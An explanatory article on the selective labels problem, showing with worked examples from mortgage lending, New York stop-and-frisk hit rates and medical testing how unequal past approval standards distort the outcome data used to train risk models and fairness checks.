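# Disparate benefit of the doubt: how unequal past approvals bias the data used to train risk models

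## Why lenders see repayment only for the people they approved

Disparate benefit of the doubt is a past decision-maker's greater willingness to approve doubtful cases from one group than from another. Kallus and Zhou (2018) introduced the term in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* to describe a problem with training data. A bank has to learn who will repay from old loans, which it has only for the people it approved. Suppose its loan officers approved doubtful applicants from one group and turned away similar applicants from another. The repayment records then include these doubtful applicants only from the first group. Even if every record is correct, a model trained on them can carry that difference into new decisions. The same thing can happen wherever an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome, as with bail, police searches, hiring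 and medical tests.

### From application to training data

A hypothetical applicant in the United States asks for a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage. The file lists income, debts, the price of the house and the size of the loan. Debt payments would take a fairly high 47% of the applicant's income. A loan officer reads the file, talks to the applicant and approves the loan. The lender then sells the mortgage to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans and publishes data on some of them. The public data include a record of the loan at origination and monthly records of the borrower's payments until the loan ends. Some years later, an analyst joins these records, marks the loan as repaid or defaulted, and adds it to the data for a new model.

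A second applicant brings the same figures on the same day, but the officer has doubts and declines the application. This application is also in the public data, because US mortgage lenders report applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, including the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the reason for the denial. But with no loan, there are no monthly payments for the analyst to record as an outcome, so the training data leaves out the second applicant.

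Denials keep many applicants out of the repayment data. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) reports that lenders denied more than 526,000 home purchase applications in 2024, about one in six. The denial rate rose from 12.2% to 15.7% as interest rates went up in 2022 and 2023, so loans from different years were screened with different strictness. Denial rates also jump by 15 to 17 percentage points where debt payments reach 50% of income, so repayment records are scarcer among the applicants whose repayment is hardest to predict.

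Public repayment data can be narrower still. Fannie Mae leaves out some loans it bought, including those with reduced documentation and those above 97% of the home's value, so that the data better reflect current lending guidelines. Private lenders' data also have gaps. The fintech platform audited in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) supplied data on 79,251 funded loans from 2019 and 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, with no overlap between the two sets. Some of the applicants in the second set were approved but turned the loan down, so they have no repayment record either.

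### Notation

The symbols here follow Kallus and Zhou.

- X stands for the recorded features of an application, such as income and debts.
- A stands for the applicant's group, such as race or sex.
- Y is the outcome: 1 if the person would repay the loan, 0 if not.
- Z is the past approval: 1 if the person got the loan and so entered the repayment data, 0 if not.
- T marks the target population, the people to whom the new model will apply. For a lender this is usually every applicant, so T = 1 for everyone.

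An applicant's group, A, is often a guess. US mortgage records include race, but lenders on the fintech platform may not collect it, so the auditors had to infer it from applicants' names. The outcome, Y, is partly hypothetical, because for a declined applicant it means what would have happened if the lender had approved the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, note that one can treat this outcome as a fact that exists but stays hidden, or as something that never exists without the loan. Their framework allows both readings. The first is simpler to reason with.

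The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X, A), the chance that an applicant with given features would repay. The training data contain X, A and Y only for people the lender approved (Z = 1), so the lender can directly estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, A, Z = 1), the chance of repayment among approved applicants with those features. This can differ from the chance among all applicants with those features.

### The selective labels problem

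Machine learning researchers call an outcome a "label", and they call this situation the selective labels problem. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant. Because judges choose whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. The paper addresses how to compare a model's decisions with those of judges, and its method relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

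*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem to medical statistics. In 1983, Begg and Greenes described "verification bias", which can lead a study to misjudge a diagnostic test when doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose to examine further. Credit modellers call training and testing a model only on approved borrowers the "known good-bad" approach. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that such tests can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. The usual precaution of holding back some data for testing does not help here, because the held-back borrowers passed through the same approval policy as the rest.

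Several other settings share the structure:

- An employer sees job performance only for the people it hired.
- A child-welfare agency trains its risk tools on the cases that caseworkers "screened in" after a report.
- Police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying a weapon only if they search that person.

Evidence from police searches can bear on lending, but researchers have to work out the direction of the bias again each time. In policing, the decision that produces the data burdens the person, so a harsh police force adds more people to its records, while a harsh lender keeps people out.

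Selective labels are a different problem from label bias, in which outcomes are measured wrongly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced more barriers to care, so the algorithm looked accurate on costs but did badly on needs. Rearrest, the usual stand-in for reoffending in criminal justice, has a similar problem. A lender's repayment records can be entirely accurate and still mislead, because they leave out the applicants it rejected. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) makes the same distinction for policing. Officers who search one group more readily create a selection problem, while officers who plant evidence on that group, or overlook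 it on others, create label bias. A lender could have both problems, for example if it also recorded late payments more leniently for favoured customers, and better bookkeeping would fix only the label bias.

### Scores, cutoffs and fairness criteria

Most lending models produce a score, and the lender then chooses a cutoff for approval. The table lists the terms used to judge the resulting decisions, with invented numbers.

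| Term | Meaning | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A model's estimate of the chance of repayment; higher means safer | An applicant scores 0.80 |
| Cutoff | The score above which the lender approves | With a cutoff of 0.75, the lender approves that applicant |
| Calibration | Scores match real repayment rates | Of all applicants who score 0.80, 80% would repay |
| True positive rate | The share of people who would repay whom the lender approves | Of 100 applicants who would repay, the lender approves 70 |
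| False positive rate | The share of people who would default whom the lender approves | Of 50 applicants who would default, the lender approves 10 |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate is the same in every group | The lender approves 70% of the women who would repay and 70% of the men |
| Equalized odds | The true and false positive rates are both the same in every group | The lender also approves 20% of the women who would default and 20% of the men |

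The last two criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. If Ŷ = 1 means that the new model approves someone, equal opportunity between groups a and b requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Calibration does not deliver this for free. A score can be calibrated within each group and still violate equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues proposed these criteria partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity, the rule that every group should have the same approval rate. They pointed out that a lender could satisfy this rule by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, so long as the rates matched. Their criteria avoid this by taking into account who would repay. Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity therefore requires repayment data, Y, for everyone. Hardt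 and colleagues assume that Y is available, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it declined would have repaid.

A lender that checks equal opportunity only on its approved borrowers can't tell whether its old policy met the criterion. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group, however harshly the lender treated one of them, and Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the measured gap is always zero. The lender can measure a gap for a new model, but only among the repayers whom the old policy approved. Kallus and Zhou built their paper on the resulting problem that a model can meet the criterion among past borrowers (Z = 1) and fail it among applicants (T = 1).

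### Recorded and unrecorded information

The size of the bias in the approved sample depends on what the original decision-maker knew. Suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded features, and 70 of them would repay.

In one version of the story the lender has money for only 50 of these loans and draws lots. On average 35 of the 50 borrowers repay. That is 70%, the same as for all 100. The approvals depended on the recorded features and on chance, and neither tells the two halves of the hundred apart. Statisticians say that the outcomes are "missing at random" given the features. The phrase is a little confusing, since approval may depend as heavily as one likes on income or debt. The requirement is only that, among people with the same X and A, approval has nothing further to do with repayment. When that holds,

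P(Y = 1 | X, A, Z = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, A),

and a lender can learn the right score from approved borrowers.

In the other version, a loan officer interviews all 100 applicants. One mentions that her employer is about to close, and another says his parents will help with the payments. Rambachan and Roth write U for such unrecorded information. The officer approves 50 applicants, of whom 42 repay. Of the 50 declined, 28 would have repaid. The records show a repayment rate of 84% for people with these features, and a model trained on those records will predict 84% for the next hundred applicants, when the true figure is still 70%. The better the officer's judgement, the more the recorded repayment rate exceeds the rate for applicants in general.

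Even in the lottery version, a correct score for each type of applicant does not make the approved sample representative of a whole group, because approved people are mostly the types with good scores. Rates averaged over the group, including the true positive rate, can still be wrong. Some types may also be missing from the sample. If a lender has never approved anyone whose debts exceed half of their income, the equation above does not help with such applicants, because the lender has no repayment data on them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selected samples often fail on selective labels even when there is no unrecorded information.

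Kallus and Zhou consider missing at random a reasonable assumption in their examples, because past decision-makers could see only applicants' observable characteristics, not whether they would repay. This argument seems insufficient where people made the decisions, since a loan officer may well have seen things that nobody typed into the file. The assumption is more plausible for a lender like the audited fintech platform, where software makes every approval and pricing decision, provided that the analyst has all the inputs the software had. Even there, applicants' own choices can make it false. Kallus and Zhou mention that some people take a better offer elsewhere. If the more creditworthy get more such offers, the borrowers who remain are a worse risk than their features suggest.

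Repayment records cannot show whether lenders held some applicants to a stricter standard, because that would require the outcomes of declined applicants. Denial data do not answer the question either. Garcia and Garriga found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than white applicants after accounting for the lender and the applicant's finances, and that observable characteristics explained at most 41% of the gap in denials. The rest could reflect information missing from the public data, a stricter standard, or both.

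The distinction matters because the two best-known analyses make different assumptions about whether the decision-maker used unrecorded information. Rambachan and Roth assume that it did, and find that harsher screening of a group can make a model's predictions *more* favourable to that group. Kallus and Zhou interpret their scores mainly under the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that approval depended only on recorded information. They find that a harshly screened group can stay at a disadvantage even after a fairness correction.

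### What "benefit of the doubt" means

Kallus and Zhou imagine a lender that accepts creditworthy applicants with lower scores from one group than from the other. Suppose two applicants both have a middling score of 0.60 and both would repay, but the lender approves the one from group a and declines the one from group b. If it does this regularly, group a's borrowers will include many people who looked doubtful but repaid, while group b's will mostly be people who looked safe from the start. Their formal definition of disparate benefit of the doubt compares, within each group, the scores of approved repayers with those of all repayers in the target population. They also define a mirror image, "disparate suspicion", which is unequal scrutiny of people who would default.

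A lender that holds everyone to one standard will still approve fewer people from a group with lower scores, so a lower approval rate for group b does not by itself establish disparate benefit of the doubt. The term also doesn't imply a motive. Rambachan and Roth model a decision-maker with a bias against one group, which may come from preferences, costs or mistaken beliefs. Kallus and Zhou also allow for limited information and for differences among decision-makers. Their loan example draws on studies of credit scoring in which policies that counted an applicant's accounts disadvantaged younger people and recent immigrants because they had had less time to open any.

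## How unequal approval standards change observed repayment rates

An invented example shows how disparate benefit of the doubt affects repayment records. Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. (These letters are names, separate from the symbol A for group membership.) In both groups, the applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If the lender approved everyone, 500 people in each group would repay.

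Suppose the lender can accurately judge each applicant's chance of repaying but holds the groups to different standards. It approves anyone in group A whose chance is above 0.6, and anyone in group B whose chance is above 0.8. In group A, 400 people get loans, their chances average 0.8, and 320 repay. In group B, 200 people get loans, their chances average 0.9, and 180 repay.

The observed repayment rates are therefore 80% for A and 90% for B. The two sets of applicants are identical, yet the group that the lender screened more harshly looks safer. Both groups also look much safer than they are, since the true repayment rate among all applicants is 50%.

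Group B has a better repayment record because the lender rejects its applicants whose chances of repaying are between 0.6 and 0.8, while approving such applicants in group A. B has 200 of these applicants, of whom 140 would have repaid. If they had received loans, B would have had 320 repayers among 400 borrowers, the same as A. Under the unequal standards, the lender approves 64% of the people in A who would repay, but only 36% of those in B.

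### Why a higher cutoff raises the observed rate

Write R for an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the lender knows, and θ for the cutoff. Then

P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = E[R | R > θ].

The left side is the observed repayment rate, and the right side is the average repayment chance among people above the cutoff. Gaebler and Goel (2024) use the same formula in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. It holds because 70% of borrowers with a chance of 0.7 repay, 80% of those with a chance of 0.8 repay, and so on, so the share of any group that repays equals the group's average chance. The formula assumes that the lender estimates the chances correctly and follows its cutoff strictly. When chances are spread evenly between the cutoff and 1, their average is halfway between the two, which gives the 80% and 90% above.

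Suppose the lender raises A's cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8. It loses 200 borrowers whose chances of repaying average 0.7. Each of them is less likely to repay than any borrower who stays, so the average among the rest goes up. However the chances are distributed, a higher cutoff can't lower the observed repayment rate, though it can leave the rate unchanged if nobody's chance lies between the old cutoff and the new one.

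For a smooth distribution, calculus gives the speed of the rise:

slope = [f(θ) / (1 − F(θ))] × (observed rate − θ).

Here f(θ) is the density of applicants at the cutoff, and 1 − F(θ) is the share of applicants above it. The observed rate is most sensitive to the cutoff when many of the approved applicants only just passed and the average borrower is far above the cutoff. In groups A and B the slope is always one half, so raising the cutoff by one percentage point raises the observed rate by half a point.

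### Equal standards can also produce unequal rates

A higher repayment rate in one group doesn't prove that the lender held that group to a stricter standard, as group C shows. C also has 1,000 applicants, but their chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so 400 of them would repay. The lender uses the same cutoff for C as for A, 0.6. It approves the 250 people in C with chances between 0.6 and 0.8, and 175 of them repay.

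| Group | Would repay, out of 1,000 | Cutoff | Approved | Repaid | Observed repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.6 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| B | 500 | 0.8 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| C | 400 | 0.6 | 250 | 175 | 70% |

A and C faced the same standard, yet their observed repayment rates differ by ten points. The marginal applicants, those who only just got a loan, are equally risky in both groups. But A also has borrowers with chances of repaying between 0.8 and 1, and C has none. These safer borrowers raise A's average but did not affect the lender's cutoff.

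Economists call this problem inframarginality because the averages include people well inside the margin as well as those at it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) credits *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres, 2002) with the first detailed discussion.

Inframarginality can even hide unequal treatment. If the lender raised C's cutoff to 0.7, it would be holding C to a stricter standard than A, but C's observed repayment rate would rise only to 75%, still below A's 80%. Anyone who judged the standards by the repayment rates would wrongly conclude that the lender had favoured C.

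The problem also arises without the artificial, evenly spread chances of repayment in this example. When Gaebler and Goel apply a 50% cutoff to two humped distributions, the observed repayment rates are 71% and 64%. In another of their examples, the groups differ in how widely their chances are spread. With the same 50% cutoff, one group gets loans 50% of the time and repays 62% of them, while the other gets loans 38% of the time and repays 67%. The second group has fewer approvals and better repayment, like group B, even though it wasn't held to a stricter standard.

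*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* addresses this problem in an audit of real loans from a fintech platform. The audit compared profits rather than default rates, because a lender that estimated risk perfectly and applied one cutoff to everyone would generally still see unequal default rates. Black borrowers and men defaulted more often than other groups on the platform, but this does not by itself show that the platform had been lenient with them.

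### The direction reverses when selection is a burden

Harsh treatment means a higher cutoff in lending but a lower one in policing, because a police stop is a burden and officers stop members of the harshly treated group on weaker suspicion. The same formula applies, with R now standing for the chance that a person is carrying a weapon. The "hit rate", the share of stops that turn up a weapon, is the average of R among the people officers stop. A lower cutoff therefore gives the harshly treated group a lower hit rate.

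Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 pedestrians, whose chances of carrying a weapon are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, so the true rate in both groups is 5%. Police stop people from the favoured group only if their chance is above 6%. They make 400 stops and find 32 weapons, a hit rate of 8%. They stop people from the other group if their chance is above 2%, which leads to 800 stops, 48 weapons and a hit rate of 6%. Police therefore record more weapons in the harshly policed group, even though they find fewer per stop.

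Selection pushes both the observed repayment rate and the hit rate above their true values. As Kallus and Zhou point out, we would expect a rational lender's borrowers to be safer than its applicants, and the people whom rational officers stop to be more suspicious than the public, whatever their group. But harshness increases the distortion in lending and reduces it in policing. A harsh lender approves a narrower range of applicants, which moves the observed repayment rate further from the true rate. Harsh officers stop more of the population, so the hit rate moves closer to the true rate (for example, 6% instead of 8% when the true rate is 5%).

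Inframarginality also affects hit rates. Simoiu and colleagues imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search every driver with a chance of at least 10%, they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. Officers apply the same threshold to both groups, but the lower hit rate for Black drivers could be mistaken for evidence that they face a lower one.

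### Hit rates in New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme

The best-known real case is the New York City Police Department's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. Officers stopped people they suspected of a crime, questioned them and often patted down their outer clothing for weapons. A stop legally requires "reasonable suspicion", which is more than a hunch but less than probable cause. To frisk someone, an officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. Officers record each stop on a form, long known as the UF-250, noting their reasons, such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements", and whether they found a weapon.

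In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, a federal judge, Scheindlin (2013), reported that police made 4.4 million stops under the programme between January 2004 and June 2012, with a peak of 686,000 in 2011. Black people accounted for 52% of the stops and about 23% of the city's residents, while white people accounted for 10% of the stops and 33% of residents. Police took no further action after 88% of the stops. Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the constitutional rights of the people who sued by stopping people without reasonable suspicion and by discriminating on race.

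Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, examined about 760,000 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. They chose these stops because success is fairly easy to define. An officer has less discretion over whether a weapon is present than over whether to make an arrest, and the weapon is what the officer was looking for. In 2011 and 2012, the hit rates were:

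- 2.5% for Black people
- 3.6% for Hispanic people
- 11% for white people

Officers found weapons, mostly knives, in 3% of the stops overall. The researchers also estimated the chance of finding a weapon in each stop from what the officer could have known beforehand. The estimated chance was below 1% in 49% of the stops of Black people, compared with 19% of the stops of white people.

The raw gap is consistent with a much lower bar for stopping Black people, but a large part of it comes from where the stops took place. Police concentrated on high-crime areas, where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and stopped people of every race there on weaker suspicion. The white hit rate was 4.5 times the Black one citywide, but on average twice the Black one within the same area and type of location. Goel and colleagues' model predicted that if the Black people in the data had been white and everything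 else about the stops had stayed the same, their hit rate would have been 3.8%, compared with the actual 2.5%.

So officers seem to have applied a lower standard to Black people in similar circumstances, though the difference is much smaller than the raw figures suggest. The two causes combined in public housing, where stops of Black people had a hit rate of only 1%. The model predicts 1.3% if the same people had been white, and 2% if they had still been Black but stopped on the street. A lower standard would reduce the group's hit rate whether it came from a person's race or their address, so the distinction matters little for the accuracy of the records.

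These rates depend heavily on which stops are counted. Scheindlin's figures cover stops for every kind of suspected crime, and show that police seized weapons from 1.0% of Black people, 1.1% of Hispanic people and 1.4% of white people stopped. This gap is much narrower, probably because many of the officers were not looking for a weapon. The forms are also incomplete. If officers are less likely to file one after a fruitless stop, the recorded hit rates are too high. In October 2026, the NYPD Monitor, a court-appointed overseer, estimated that officers had still failed to report 18% of their stops in 2025.

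The programme is now far smaller. *NYPD specialized units keep making unconstitutional stops* (Chaffers, 2026) cites a police spokesperson's figure of under 30,000 reported stops in 2025. Standards still vary within the department. *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026) reports that the monitor judged 17% of stops by specialized units unlawful in 2025, compared with 6% for other officers. About one in five of the specialized units' stops led to an arrest, against more than four in ten for the others. Stops made on weaker suspicion would be expected to produce this pattern, but the two groups are not directly comparable, because specialized units mostly initiate their own stops while other officers more often respond to emergency calls.

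### Unequal numbers alone do not distort the rate

Approving half as many applicants from group B as from group A does not by itself distort the observed repayment rates. Suppose the lender ignores repayment chances and draws names at random, approving 40% of A and 20% of B. It makes the same 400 and 200 loans as before, but now 200 of A's borrowers and 100 of B's can be expected to repay. Both observed rates are then 50%, which is correct.

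B's rate would be less precise because it is based on fewer loans. Its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for A. The lottery is also unfair to group B, whose applicants have half the chance of a loan, but this unfairness doesn't show in the repayment rates. In the original example, the lender distorts the rates by approving people selectively, and more selectively in one group than in the other.

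Selectivity depends on the lender's judgement as well as its cutoff. Suppose the lender gives B's 200 loans to the 100 safest applicants and to 100 others drawn at random from the remaining 900. About 95 of the first hundred and 45 of the second would repay, for an observed rate of 70%. B now looks riskier than A, whose observed rate is 80%, even though B still gets half as many loans. Approving 200 of the same 1,000 people has produced observed rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, depending on who was chosen.

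New York's police went through something like this experiment in late 2013, when court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the programme led to a sharp drop in stops. Officers made 33,683 stops for suspected weapons in the last four months of 2012 and 3,985 in the same months of 2013, a fall of 88%. If they had cut stops at random, the hit rate would have stayed at about 3%. Goel and colleagues found that it rose to 11%, so officers had mostly given up the less promising stops. Goel and colleagues also estimate that the 3,985 stops their model ranked highest would have had a hit rate of 17%, so officers could have been more selective still.

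## How approved-only records shape the risk score

A model's score for an applicant is roughly the observed repayment rate of people whose applications look similar. Unequal approval standards can therefore distort scores in the same way they distort group averages. The effect depends on whether the loan officers had information missing from the model's data, and on what the lender trains the model to predict. The same harsh screening can raise a group's scores under one training method and lower them under another.

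### When approvals used only recorded features

If software made every past decision and the analyst has all its inputs, outcomes are missing at random. A model can then learn the right scores for the kinds of applicant the lender approved, even if the lender required a credit score of 60 from group A and 80 from group B. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) note that logistic regression, a standard model in credit scoring, needs no correction in this case. This assumes that the regression's formula has the right shape.

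However, the lender has no outcomes below its old cutoffs, so any prediction there is an extrapolation. Suppose the true chance of repaying is 51% at a credit score of 30, 75% at 50, 91% at 70 and 99% at 90, in both groups. Each extra point raises that chance by less as scores rise. An analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of group A's borrowers, whose scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100. The line is within three percentage points of the truth for all of them, but at a score of 30 it predicts a 75% chance of repaying instead of the true 51%. A line fitted to group B's borrowers, whose scores run from 80 to 100, is within one percentage point of the truth for them but predicts 87% at a score of 30.

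Group B's predictions are more flattering because its cutoff was harsher, even though nobody used any unrecorded information. The effect would reverse if each extra point mattered more as scores rose, because both lines would then be too pessimistic below the cutoffs, especially B's. The analyst can't check which way the curve bends at low credit scores without outcomes for people with those scores.

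More flexible models have this problem too. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that approved applicants by score, added their outcomes to its data and retrained its model, repeating this 500 times. The model was built from decision trees and could use every feature that mattered, but it still gave more optimistic scores than a model trained on everyone, because some common types of applicant never appeared among the approved. Tests on approved borrowers suggested that about 1.4% of the people the model selected would default. When it selected from new applicants, the default rate was about 21%.

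The same paper has rare evidence from a real lender, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have declined. In this random sample, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers approved in the usual way. Monedo's usual approvals were fully automated, so they probably depended mostly on recorded features.

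A lender that screens well should approve applicants who are safer than average, so the difference between 39% and 66% doesn't by itself show that Monedo's scores were wrong. But the difference does make approved borrowers a poor test of a model. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so guessing would get 0.5. Monedo's model had an AUC of about 0.80 on the random sample, and tests on approved borrowers typically missed the true figure by about 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that missing outcomes did more harm when the lender evaluated its model than when it trained the model.

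*AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, trained on approved applicants and then applied to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk, eight medium risk and none low risk. Because none of the 264 has a repayment record, this result shows only that the model's ratings match the earlier rejections. The paper treats it as evidence that the model generalizes to rejected applicants, but a model could produce the same ratings if it had learned only how little these applicants resembled past borrowers.

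### When officers used unrecorded information

A lender usually can't tell from its own records whether approvals depended on information missing from them. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), which reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, finds that the data can't be used to identify what a correction for declined applicants is meant to correct. Even when a lender relies on software, approvals can depend on unrecorded information. Kozodoi and colleagues mention staff who overrule a good score because of a court judgment against the applicant, and features that an old model used but the lender had to drop, for example because of new privacy rules.

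Rambachan and Roth's model puts this unrecorded information at the centre. They set it out for police searches and then extend it to loans and hiring. In the lending version, an officer sees an applicant's recorded features X, group A and unrecorded information U. From these the officer correctly works out R, the applicant's chance of repaying, and approves the loan if

R ≥ c for the favoured group, or

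R ≥ c + τ for the other group.

Here c is the ordinary cutoff and τ is the strength of the officer's bias. Economists call this "taste-based discrimination", an idea that goes back to a 1957 book by Gary Becker. The officer acts as if lending to the second group carried an extra cost, and so demands a higher chance of repayment.

An analyst then trains a model on the approved borrowers. The analyst has X and A but not U, so the best possible model learns the average repayment rate among approved people with the same features and group. Rambachan and Roth ask how this average changes as τ increases.

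The proof is short. Take all the applicants from the harshly screened group who share one set of recorded features, and let m be their average chance of repaying. Unrecorded information puts each person somewhat above or below m. The officer approves those who are far enough above it, so the model's score for people with these features is

m + E[R − m | R − m ≥ c + τ − m].

The officer's bias doesn't affect m, because it doesn't change who applies. But it raises the threshold inside the brackets, so the score rises with τ or stays the same, just as a group's observed repayment rate does when its cutoff goes up.

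Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 1 shows that in policing, the more biased officers are against Black pedestrians, the lower the chance of contraband that the model predicts for them, while its predictions for white pedestrians don't change. Corollary 3 covers lending and hiring, where bias means a higher bar for a loan or job instead of a lower bar for a search. There, more bias raises the harshly treated group's predicted repayment or productivity. A lender that applies a fixed cutoff to these scores will approve everyone in that group whom it would have approved with less biased data, and possibly more people. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

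The effect can be large, as the earlier example shows, where the cutoffs were 0.6 for group A and 0.8 for group B. Suppose that all 2,000 applicants look identical on paper apart from their group, so that nothing the officer knew about their chances was recorded. The model then has only each group's observed repayment rate to learn from. It predicts an 80% chance of repayment for everyone in A and 90% for everyone in B, when the true rate is 50% for both.

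With a cutoff of 0.85, the lender would now approve every applicant from B and none from A. It would expect 900 of its 1,000 new borrowers to repay, but only 500 would. Harsh screening has made the model less accurate for B, with an error of 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for A, but the error favours B. Rambachan and Roth point out that a model can become more biased in the statistical sense, by moving further from the truth, while becoming more favourable to the group that suffered the discrimination.

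The same logic works against a group that the old policy favoured. If the lender had set a lower cutoff of 0.4 for B, B's borrowers would have repaid 70% of the time and the model would have ranked B below A. Rambachan and Roth warn that a model trained on decisions that deliberately favoured a group, as in affirmative action, could be biased against that group.

Rambachan and Roth also prove the result for officers who make random errors in judging applicants, as long as the errors are unrelated to the unrecorded information and to repayment among people with the same features. The distribution of errors must also have an increasing hazard, as the bell curve does. Roughly, very large errors have to be rare enough that a higher bar still selects better applicants. If they were common, the people who cleared a very high bar might be mostly people the officer had badly overrated.

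### When the label contains the decision

Bias reversal depends on training the model to predict repayment among approved borrowers. Leaving out declined applicants wastes much of a lender's data, so a lender may want to include them. It could instead train a model on all applicants to predict the officer's decision, Z. In the example, the lender approved 400 of the 1,000 people in A and 200 of the 1,000 in B, so this model would predict a 40% chance of approval for A and 20% for B.

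Another way is to count every declined applicant as a defaulter. The label is then Y × Z, which equals 1 only if the lender approved the person and the person repaid. There were 320 such people in A and 180 in B, so the model would predict 32% for A and 18% for B. The relative gap is a little smaller than for predicted approvals because B's borrowers repaid more often, but A's prediction is still higher because B received half as many loans.

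| Outcome the model predicts | People in the training data | Score for A | Score for B | Effect of harsher screening on a group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved borrowers | 80% | 90% | Rises (bias reversal) |
| Approval | All applicants | 40% | 20% | Falls (bias inheritance) |
| Repayment, with declined applicants counted as defaulters | All applicants | 32% | 18% | Falls (bias inheritance) |

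Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 2 covers predicted approvals, and Theorem 3 covers the combined label, approved and repaid. In the policing version, both predictions rise as officers become more biased against Black pedestrians. In lending, a higher bar for a group removes some of its approved applicants and adds none, so neither the share who are approved nor the share who are approved and repay can rise. Both theorems also hold if the officers make random errors. When a model is trained on either of these labels, the bias changes what it is predicting, but when it is trained on repayment among borrowers, the bias changes only who is in the data.

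Rambachan and Roth note that hiring models often copy human decisions. A British medical school did something similar in the 1980s. According to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), an employee wrote a program to reproduce the choices of earlier human selectors. To make the results match, the employee gave negative weights to women and to applicants who were not white. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, found that the program had replicated the selectors' existing discrimination. The employee chose these weights rather than leaving a model to find them, although *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) presents the case as an example of a computer learning from biased training data.

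Models can learn such a pattern without any field for race or sex. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) tested this with real clinical notes and simulated treatment decisions that were biased against Black patients. The researchers removed references to race from the notes, but models trained on the decisions still gave biased recommendations. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) found a similar result in simulated recruitment, where models used variables correlated with group membership.

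Counting declined applicants as defaulters is a simple and popular technique in credit scoring, but it can make a model much less accurate. On Monedo's random sample, a model trained this way had an AUC of 0.668, the worst of the ten training methods that Kozodoi and colleagues compared. A model that ignored the declined applicants had an AUC of 0.798. The technique assumes that no declined applicant would have repaid, which is a bad assumption for a lender that historically accepted only 20% to 40% of its applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues did not look at groups, so their results measure the loss of accuracy and not the unfairness that Theorem 3 describes. Other forms of reject inference try to estimate the missing outcomes more carefully.

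### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Medical researchers often use the combined label. For example, some definitions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, depend on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as not having sepsis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that researchers accept this because often only a small fraction of patients have had the test, and a model trained on them alone might not apply to anyone else.

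Chang and colleagues call it "disparate censorship" when doctors test two groups at different rates, which hides the outcomes of the less-tested group more often. They call it "undertesting" when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Unequal rates alone don't establish undertesting, because a healthier group might reasonably get fewer tests. Equal rates don't rule it out either, because a sicker group may need more tests than it gets. Likewise, unequal approval rates alone don't establish disparate benefit of the doubt, and equal approval rates don't rule it out.

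Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups have an infection. Doctors test the second group less, so they find 80 of the infections in the first group and only 50 in the second. If the untested patients count as healthy, the recorded infection rates are 8% and 5%. A model that can distinguish the groups will rate patients in the second group as less likely to be infected, and doctors who follow it will test them even less. In this example the test is a benefit, as a loan is in lending.

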